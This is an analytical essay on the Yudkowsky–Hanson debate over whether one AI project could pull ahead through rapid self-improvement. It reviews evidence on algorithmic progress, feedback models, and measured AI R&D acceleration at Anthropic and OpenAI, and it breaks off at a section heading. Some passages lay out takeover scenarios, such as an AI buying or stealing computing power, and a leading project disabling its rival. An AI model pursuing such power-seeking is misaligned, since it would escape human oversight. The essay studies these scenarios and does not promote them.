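Yudkowsky inferred from comparing humans with chimpanzees that a few changes to the design of a mind can matter enormously. The two species had a common ancestor a few million years ago, and evolution works mostly by small changes to existing parts. Human brains are about four times larger than chimpanzee brains but otherwise similar. Yet humans live all over the planet and have been to the moon, while chimpanzees survive only where people let them. In his 2013 technical report, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that we can learn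 little from the difference in size because most of the differences "are almost certainly algorithmic". If blind evolution could find such changes, an AI project might find some too.

He had also used the example at the live debate in 2011, to answer Hanson's point that knowledge takes a long time to build up. He said that other species had been accumulating useful adaptations for millions of years longer than humans. Humans overtook them through architecture, he argued, and an animal without that architecture "isn't really in the running".

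Hanson replied that people beat the other primates mainly because they could share culture. Someone who works out how to make a better spear can teach others, whose children start with the better spear. Below a certain quality of teaching and copying, each generation loses roughly as much knowledge as it gains. Slightly above it, knowledge builds up for as long as the species lasts. A modest change in the brain can move a species past this threshold, so a large eventual advantage is little evidence of a large change. Hanson told AI Impacts that, in his reading of the research on human uniqueness, several modest improvements to the brain had made language and culture possible.

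He illustrated the point by imagining some people with a better brain design left in a forest, cut off from everyone else. The rest of humanity would still outcompete them, he said, because it has far more accumulated knowledge.

The reply explains why humans needed so long to become powerful. But it also partly supports Yudkowsky's view, since a small change at a threshold has a huge effect. Humans outgrew every other primate, and the others could not buy or copy what humans had. The human case is therefore a real example of local growth, though by a whole species rather than a single project. An AI company's rivals are much better placed to keep up than chimpanzees were, because they employ the same sort of people, read the same papers and can often rent the same computers.

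The starting point also differs, because modern AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Every serious project therefore begins with much of the culture that took people so long to build. Learning to use culture separated humans from chimpanzees, but a project in 2026 cannot pull ahead that way because its competitors have already done the same, so it would need to find some other threshold.

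AI Impacts asked Hanson what might change his mind. He wanted to see big, lumpy innovations that had made a large difference to a system's performance, and said evidence of important architectural differences between human and primate brains would particularly influence him.

### One general design, enormous computers

Staff on the Cyc project typed in millions of facts about the world by hand so that a program could reason from them. In 2008 Hanson called the resulting knowledge base truly spectacular in size and scope, and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky thought these facts gave the program almost no knowledge of the real world. He was right, and by 2011 Hanson had partly conceded the point.

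Most of today's leading AI systems are based on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers train one large network on text, and it learns to translate, write programs, answer medical questions and do mathematics without a separate hand-built module for each. This fits poorly with Hanson's expectation that a broadly capable AI would need thousands of good modules from thousands of contributors.

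Hanson could answer that the detail still exists but is now inside the network, which learned from text that people wrote over centuries. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* makes a similar case, noting that the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists eighteen authors for its section on data, more than for its section on architecture. I accept the point about detail, but it does not support Hanson's conclusion that no single project could produce enough modules. A company that trains on public text does not have to produce them, because it collects what millions of people have already written.

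Game-playing programs provide mixed evidence on the value of this inherited content. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned to play Go far better than any person without studying human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his side. Hanson called it very small evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information, started from records of human games, and language models depend even more heavily on human writing.

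Yudkowsky did much worse on computing power. He estimated in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could probably run a mind about as clever as a person's, and that one from 1996 might be enough. Instead, AI became useful as companies used vastly more computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the current boom in 2012, owed much of its success to graphics chips that let its makers train a far larger network. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in AI training runs doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky later said this happened because researchers had not been clever enough to manage with less. He may be right that a better method exists, but a team in a basement would have to find it before companies with billions of dollars did.

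*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, judges that Hanson's predictions held up slightly better overall. It rates Yudkowsky as more accurate on Cyc and on whether AI would come before brain emulations, and Hanson as more accurate on computing power, on whether AI systems could exchange what they had learned, and on whether one project's improvements would help another.

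The case that AI systems can exchange what they have learned is shaky. One commenter objected that averaging two networks works for some image generators, but that language models have no comparable way to share their internal knowledge. Another thought developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have guessed. The case that methods spread between projects is much stronger, since a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text.

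The same scoring favours Hanson on the number of ideas, but it relies largely on a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Both models are transformers, so comparing them can show how much the refinements were worth, but it leaves out the transformer itself, the idea that a believer in large ideas would most want to count.

Yudkowsky has since claimed that the debate vindicated him on simple, general architectures, because Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". He remembered arguing that people can design cars without having a special part of the brain for it. A search of the 700-page debate, done as part of the scoring, did not find that argument. Yudkowsky had made a related claim, that an AI as good as a person at biology research would need a mind able to learn many other jobs. That is a prediction about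 the breadth of the AI's abilities, not about whether its design would be simple.

One commenter gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson a clear advantage on computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. This breakdown is more useful than the overall score because generality and cost bear on different parts of the dispute. A general design lets one project build a broadly capable system, but the huge investment required makes it hard for that project to be small or secret.

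### How much did the largest ideas contribute?

Researchers can now measure some of what Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. A common measure of algorithmic progress is how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result as an older one. A method that needs a tenth as many arithmetic operations is ten times as efficient.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 AI models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability *C* to the number of operations *F* in its training:

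*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit from extra computation and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from comparing larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family are built with the same methods. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

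The Llama families gave quite different values of *k*, so the true figure could be anywhere from one (no progress at all) to fifty. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also cautions that, although three well-known estimates agree that costs halve every six to eight months, two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running it.

A rate of sixfold a year could come from one big idea or from hundreds of small ones. Ho and colleagues found one possible sign of a big idea. From April 2024, the leading models improved almost twice as fast as before, which roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before they answer. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the change began some months before the first reasoning models appeared, and the method also detected a speed-up 38 percent of the time in simulated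 data that had none.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much each idea contributed to the efficiency of language models. It starts from an earlier estimate that they became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small transformers, removed one modern refinement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most refinements improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older type of network, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

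They then trained models of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach the lower of two performance levels, the older network, an LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer. To reach the higher level, it needed 29 times as much. If the trend holds up to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a typical training run for a notable model in 2023 though far from the largest, the transformer's advantage would be 352 times. A second idea also became more valuable at scale. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

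| Source of the gain, at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Change from LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two ideas account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. That is very lumpy progress, and it is close to the kind of example Hanson had asked to see.

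The figure of 352 is extrapolated from a trend that starts at training runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, about a million times smaller than the runs it describes, so a small error in the trend's slope would make the figure far too high or too low. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two slopes by a quarter, the two ideas still accounted for most of the gain. Their total estimate is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier one, and many small innovations could account for part of that gap.

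If the finding is roughly right, it undermines one of Hanson's main kinds of evidence, the smooth records of progress that he and Grace pointed to. A single idea that becomes more valuable with scale will also produce a smooth record if developers steadily use more computing power, and their computing budgets grew about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each word. A series of ever larger models of this kind seems to gain 63 percent in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout.

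The same finding implies that a small secret team would be at a disadvantage. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a method saves a tenth of the compute in a small training run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. A team with modest computers would gain little from such a method and might discard it. The large companies would notice its value and benefit most from it.

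If the field's efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, a company that had such an idea to itself would be log *g* / log *r* years ahead, where *g* is the factor by which the idea improves efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models were equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, that is a lead of about fifteen months. The transformer's factor of 352 gives a little over three years. These figures are rough because the two studies measure efficiency differently, but a lead of that size would be serious.

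Google did not gain a dominant lead from the transformer, because it published the idea and OpenAI and others built on it. Reasoning models from both OpenAI (o1 and o3) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) advanced the frontier. The record so far therefore supports Yudkowsky's belief in large ideas better than his expectation that one project would keep them to itself. Hanson was wrong, or at least too confident, in arguing that progress comes from many small ideas, but his conclusion that no single project would dominate has held so far because the large ideas spread between projects.

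### The detail that makes a large idea work

A count of efficiency gains can still undervalue small improvements. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient, far less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains.

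The gain from better text looks much like the accumulation of small improvements Hanson describes. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from a much larger sweep of the web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the text that improves a model. Researchers made this progress through years of collecting, cleaning and testing text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress, and that a handful of ideas whose benefits grow with scale may explain much of the rest.

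Patel and Han warn that selecting text carefully probably matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of mediocre material without harm. They also think efficiency is the wrong way to judge many improvements in model design. They compare the improved designs to a container ship, which may be no faster than a sailing boat but can carry far more without tipping over. Many small changes stopped large training runs from failing, or let them fit on the available machines.

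This makes the division between two big ideas and a remainder that accounts for 12 percent less clear-cut. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, and many of the small changes made larger runs possible. Hanson seems to be right here that big ideas need many small ones to work. Even after a rival learned the big idea, lacking the small ones might hold it back for a while.

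### Ideas that companies keep to themselves

The transformer was public from the start, but leading companies now publish much less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how small developers catch up with large ones. It acknowledges that a leading firm may be able to use secrecy, private data or methods that work only with its own systems to stop its innovations from spreading. In the model, small developers still catch up eventually if some progress remains shared.

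Anthropic has supplied some evidence about unpublished methods. In December, its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, and outsiders had generally overestimated the number. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

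The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported similar remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs", 2026). He said the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do, though it cannot see their figures. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post on the announcement, noted that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

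Anthropic's statement shifts the evidence somewhat towards Yudkowsky's view. If outsiders overestimated the computation so badly, the company probably has methods they did not know about, and those methods are good enough to affect who leads. But we can't tell from the statement whether these methods amount to one large idea or hundreds of small ones. The statement also doesn't make the team in the basement plausible again, because a good desktop computer of 2008, at about fifty billion operations a second, would need some sixty million years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

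Even if a leading project keeps its methods secret, rivals who know what is possible can look for their own way to do it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025, the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that most of this result comes from a few models, including the largest Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose makers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could therefore easily match them with less. Without those models, the commenter expected a rate close to earlier estimates. Even at the usual earlier estimate of threefold a year, the computation needed to match today's leader would fall by almost nine tenths in two years.

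## Could an AI that improves itself leave everyone else behind?

Yudkowsky's main reply to Hanson is that AI would change the kind of mind that innovates. Farmers, scientists and engineers all worked with the same kind of brain, and could not use the knowledge they built up to make it larger or faster. An AI that can redesign itself could use each gain in ability to look for the next, so the growth of past economies may be a poor guide to how fast it would improve.

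The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design a still better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to treat this conclusion as a quantitative question rather than a certainty.

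### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky thinks the most important quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking power an AI gets when it uses its existing thinking power to give itself more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. He introduces the idea by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor.

A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago raised *k* to 1.0006. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before the team shut the reactor down.

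The doubling took two minutes only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, when the products of earlier splits break down. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on the delay between steps as well as on *k*. An AI could rewrite its own code or rent more servers quickly, but it would have to wait much longer for someone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky adds that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

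He then describes three ways AI could turn out. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1 because each further improvement takes exponentially more work. If a million units of work yield only about 20 units (the logarithm of a million), adding those 20 to the original million barely changes the next result.

In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, *k* is just above 1, roughly as it has been for the world economy. AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work and growth speeds up for everyone, perhaps until the economy doubles every few months. A single AI contributes very little to computer science compared with billions of people, so its efforts to improve itself hardly matter. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.

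In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, *k* is well above 1 and the steps are short. The first AI to reach this point improves its software, buys or steals much more computing power, and is soon clever enough to invent new manufacturing technology. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as support, because large gains in ability did not seem to need exponentially more selection. He calls his summary of the evidence "incredibly oversimplified".

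### A small model of the feedback

Suppose each doubling of research effort yields *r* doublings of software ability, and the software does the research, so doubling its ability doubles the research effort. If a company doubles its effort once, perhaps by buying more chips, its software improves by *r* doublings. This raises the research effort by *r* doublings, which yields a further *r*<sup>2</sup> doublings of ability, then *r*<sup>3</sup>, and so on.

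| Round | Doublings gained, *r* = 0.7 | Ability so far | Doublings gained, *r* = 1.3 | Ability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.6× | 1.30 | 2.5× |
| 2 | 0.49 | 2.3× | 1.69 | 7.9× |
| 3 | 0.34 | 2.9× | 2.20 | 36× |

If *r* is 0.7, the gains shrink each round and the total never passes 2.33 doublings, about a fivefold improvement. If *r* is 1.3, each round brings a larger gain than the last, and this continues until something lowers *r*.

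Even at the lower value, the company ends up with more than three times as many doublings as it would without the feedback. If it keeps buying chips, it can improve very fast for years while *r* stays below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same point with a more detailed model, in which rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the feedback sustains itself.

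The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. Burtsev assumes that about half a year passes before a gain in ability speeds up research, because a company first has to test the new methods and train a new model. Three rounds would then take eighteen months. More researchers or chips can speed up the work within a round, but they cannot make growth arbitrarily fast unless the company also shortens the wait for the next model.

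*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the strength of the feedback from real data. Its test multiplies three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much effective research effort rises with AI ability, and how much AI ability rises with better algorithms. If the product is above 1, AI progress can accelerate without growth in staff or computing power.

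They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Ho and colleagues built by combining many test scores. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. In the small model this corresponds to an *r* of about 0.6. The estimate is rough, and they think the true value has been rising.

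On this analysis, Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow down because good ideas become harder to find or because something else runs short, such as computing power for experiments. An AI with excellent ideas would still have to wait for experiments to show which of them work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments.

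AI may also be much better at some parts of the research than others. Suppose a model's cost comes equally from two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most of the work people pay for. A company with that kind of AI could lead the world in AI research without being able to produce more than the rest of the world.

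### What if the feedback works outside the project too?

Hanson can accept nearly all of this, including a value of *r* above 1. His reply, which he made on Overcoming Bias in 2014, is that a project gains little from feedback that works "nearly as strongly" outside it. If everyone has an *r* of 1.3, everyone's software becomes 36 times as able in three rounds, and the project is no further ahead than when it started. This point is central to the dispute because showing that an explosion would be fast takes different evidence from showing that it would be confined to one project.

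However, whether "nearly" is close enough depends on how many rounds the process runs. Suppose *r* is 1.3 inside the project and 1.2 outside. After three rounds, the outsiders' software is about 21 times as able as before, and the project's lead over them has grown by a factor of less than 1.8. Hanson would be right to call that a modest advantage. But after eight rounds, the lead would have grown by more than eleven doublings, or over 2,000-fold. The project's own software would by then have improved about two-billion-fold, and it is hard to believe that no bottleneck would intervene first.

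When *r* is below 1, the same difference produces only a small lead. If *r* is 0.7 inside the project and 0.6 outside, the project never gains more than a factor of 1.8 on the others, however many rounds pass. Hanson's rejoinder is therefore very strong while feedback fades. Once feedback sustains itself, the rejoinder holds only if outsiders benefit almost equally or the explosion ends soon.

Yudkowsky accepted that this was a separate question, and he discussed local and distributed explosions in a section of his 2013 report. He asked why the country with the most knowledge does not keep pulling ahead of the others, and answered that knowledge crosses borders. Human ancestors did pull away from other primates, because their genetic improvements could not spread to other species. The disagreement is then about whether AI improvements will spread like knowledge between countries or stay where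 they arise, like genes within a species. He had argued in the debate that one AI's improvements might be of little use to an AI with a different design.

In Burtsev's model, several laboratories may together sustain an explosion that none of them could sustain alone, a possibility neither man had emphasised. If two identical laboratories each have an internal *r* of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 of a doubling for every doubling the other achieves, then a doubling at both brings 1.1 doublings at each in the next round. A laboratory that cuts itself off goes back to 0.7, and each round of improvement is then smaller than the last. This strengthens Hanson's argument that isolation is a disadvantage.

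Burtsev compared closed laboratories with an open network in simulations that run from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. That transition took 6.1 years with closed laboratories and 2.8 years in the open network, even though he gave the open network a fifth less research effort. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so these times are not forecasts. But the simulations show that sharing could make an intelligence explosion both faster and less local.

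### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson opened his debate with Yudkowsky on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool. He based it on the fact that people use tools to improve other tools. A better lathe, for instance, helps an engineer make better drills, which may help make a better lathe. When such loops are short and strong, a whole set of tools can improve together very quickly. Hanson thought these bursts of improvement usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

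UberTool's managers believe they have found another such set of tools. Their plan to keep it to themselves works only if the feedback is very strong inside the company and hardly any of it leaks out.

The next day on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that Douglas Engelbart had come closer to trying this than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart, an American engineer, proposed in a 1962 paper, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. He led a skilled team at the Stanford Research Institute that used its own inventions every day. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, videoconferencing and an early form of linked documents.

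In *Friendly Teams*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked whether Engelbart's team was an ideal case for the UberTool story. This small group understood the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone else, and set out to use it to improve itself. But the team did not displace anybody. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the 1970s, and his staff dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

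Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. A mouse and a screen help someone write and edit, but the person's brain still does almost all the hard thinking, and Engelbart could not upgrade it. In the small model, his team had an *r* far below 1. This is a fair reply. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a head start in useful tools does not produce an explosion by itself, but it doesn't show much about a machine that can do the research.

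The laboratory's inventions did spread, but slowly. In 1998, the forecaster Paul Saffo introduced Engelbart's talk at Stanford, published as Engelbart and Ruilifson's *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (1999), by saying that the industry still had not worked out how to use his ideas from thirty years before. A reader of Overcoming Bias thought that Engelbart had been right about computers, which were tools that improved one another and did take over the world, but that most of the innovation had come from other people.

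### Signs of feedback in 2026

Researchers can now look for this feedback inside AI companies. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal data for eleven weeks and interview about fifteen of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

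The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less closely to the tests.

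Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Simply subtracting that part would leave Anthropic moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

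In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude worked under human supervision. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such growth often slows as the easier work runs out.

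Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he is right, research progress may not have doubled, because the experiments may not run any faster.

These figures measure how much AI has sped up research so far. For *r* to exceed 1, each improvement would have to lead to a larger one, and a single doubling of pace cannot establish that. Two months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that *r* was below 1. METR's findings make it more plausible that *r* is approaching 1.

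At OpenAI, the evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. The company published the loss for thirteen of its models on its own private code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, after a break in the trend in February.

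The loss does not capture much of what matters, because companies train their models further after this stage. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A sevenfold change in the loss trend therefore does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall.

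It also does not show that AI caused the change. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. It then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with computing power it could not use before. If so, the steep stretch is mostly catching up and should flatten out.

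### One firm or several?

The two accelerations began only a few months apart, around October 2025 at Anthropic and February 2026 at OpenAI. The measurements are too different to show which company gained more, but they don't support the idea that one project has feedback and its nearest rival has none. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve in December, and it falls over time as OpenAI's does.

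There is a good case that Anthropic's acceleration is an example of diffusion. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong separated the capability scores by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have learned to train reasoning models on a large scale a year or so after OpenAI.

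METR, which had seen internal data that nostalgebraist had not, also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Both accounts could be partly true. If the slower spread of a method explains most of the acceleration, then OpenAI had a real advantage and led the field for about a year until a rival caught up, which would fit Hanson's view.

The companies' attitude to secrecy is closer to UberTool's. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing the loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He published them anyway because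 he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

Unlike UberTool, both companies sell their tools, so outsiders can use the same kind of coding agents for their own research, but they do not get the full benefit. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, notes that the companies have stronger models than the ones they release. He guesses that the companies run these models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have. METR's estimate for Anthropic rose when METR counted unreleased models.

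Hanson's "outside" therefore covers two different groups. A rival laboratory with its own models and computers can probably get feedback almost as strong as the leader's, while a software firm that rents Claude gets better tools but cannot train a better Claude. Current evidence fits an acceleration shared by a few companies, so Hanson's rejoinder is a stronger objection to a single winner than to a small group leaving everyone else behind.

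### A society instead of a single mind

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. They reject the idea that one machine will improve itself to godlike ability. They argue that earlier leaps came from new ways of combining minds. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that nobody inside them fully understood, such as running the grain accounts of a Sumerian city.

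Evans and colleagues also found, in earlier experiments, that individual reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different points of view as they work. Nobody had trained the models to do this, since the training rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers strengthened this conversational behaviour, the models reasoned more accurately. AI agents can already copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. Evans and colleagues want designers to borrow from what social scientists know about teams, courts and markets.

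This is a reasonable challenge to the idea that more intelligence must mean one bigger mind, but a much weaker challenge to the idea that one project could win. Yudkowsky had deliberately written of a smarter-than-human "agency" to include well-coordinated groups. A company that runs a million copies of its best model has a society of agents in the sense Evans and colleagues describe, but if the copies all work on the company's own research and keep the results inside, the company is still a single project. Evans and colleagues' forecast counts against a single winner only if many different owners control the agents and can refuse to cooperate.

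## How long a lead would the first project need?

A project that improves itself quickly could leave a rival behind if the rival starts the same process late enough. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out how late by comparing the length of the takeoff with the lead, meaning how far ahead in time the first project is of the next one. If the takeoff is shorter than the lead, the first project has no equal for a while.

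### Gaps in earlier technology races

Bostrom estimated a typical lead from six twentieth-century technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important. These are his dates for three of them:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | United Kingdom, 1952 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
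| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | United Kingdom, 1979 |

The first project led the second by 36 months for the fusion bomb, four months for the intercontinental missile and one month for human spaceflight. Bostrom concluded that leads of a few months to a few years are normal. Such a lead would outlast a takeoff of days or weeks but not one of decades.

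Six cases is a small sample, and half of the gaps were four months or less. The races were also between two very large states, and the one that was behind often had spies, published research and the knowledge that the technology was possible. Gaps were much longer when knowledge spread slowly. China kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years and made revealing it punishable by death.

Mathematical inventions may be a closer parallel to AI, because nobody has to build a factory to use them. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. So a secret lead of several years was possible in a field with no factories for outsiders to notice, but it did not bring Britain close to controlling the world.

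Bostrom finds very fast and very slow takeoffs easier to judge than one that lasts a year, with the second project six months behind the first. The two projects might not share power in this case, even though their takeoffs overlap. Suppose each project takes nine months to reach the crossover, after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to finish. The leader finishes in month 12, and its rival does not reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader could use the three months in between to disable its rival permanently.

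He also thought that a rival might need many months to switch to a better method, even if it could watch the leader closely. Larks, a member of Grace's reading group, doubted this because a government with access to the leader's code could simply run it. Another member, DanielFilan, replied that the code might not suit the rival's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own method was losing. For today's systems, Larks's argument is stronger, at least if the rival steals the finished model and has enough suitable chips. A rival that stole only the idea would still have to train a model.

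### Imitation, monitoring and seizure

Diffusion, the spread of an innovation to others, usually helps whoever is behind. Bostrom accepts this but doubts that the effect grows steadily as the gap widens. A rival that falls too far behind may not understand the leader's innovations, or may lack the equipment to use them. The leader may also get better at keeping secrets. Human organisations leak partly because their members have their own interests and competitors can hire disgruntled employees, a problem that an AI system made of loyal parts would not have.

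Governments could end a lead more abruptly. Bostrom expected a state to nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and to try theft, bribery or force against projects abroad. To do so, the state would have to notice the project in time. In 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking, and he thought AI research would be hard to monitor because it needed only a personal computer.

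The leading projects now fill huge data centres and raise money from the public, so a government can hardly miss them. A company is therefore much less likely to be able to take over the world before anyone intervenes. But a government that seizes the leading project also gains its lead and can add the state's resources to it, so seizure protects better against a dominant company than against a dominant country.

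Countries could also pool their efforts, though Bostrom thought this would be difficult for anything so important to security. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him because the Americans would not even share their milking machinery.

### Did Bostrom assume what he needed to prove?

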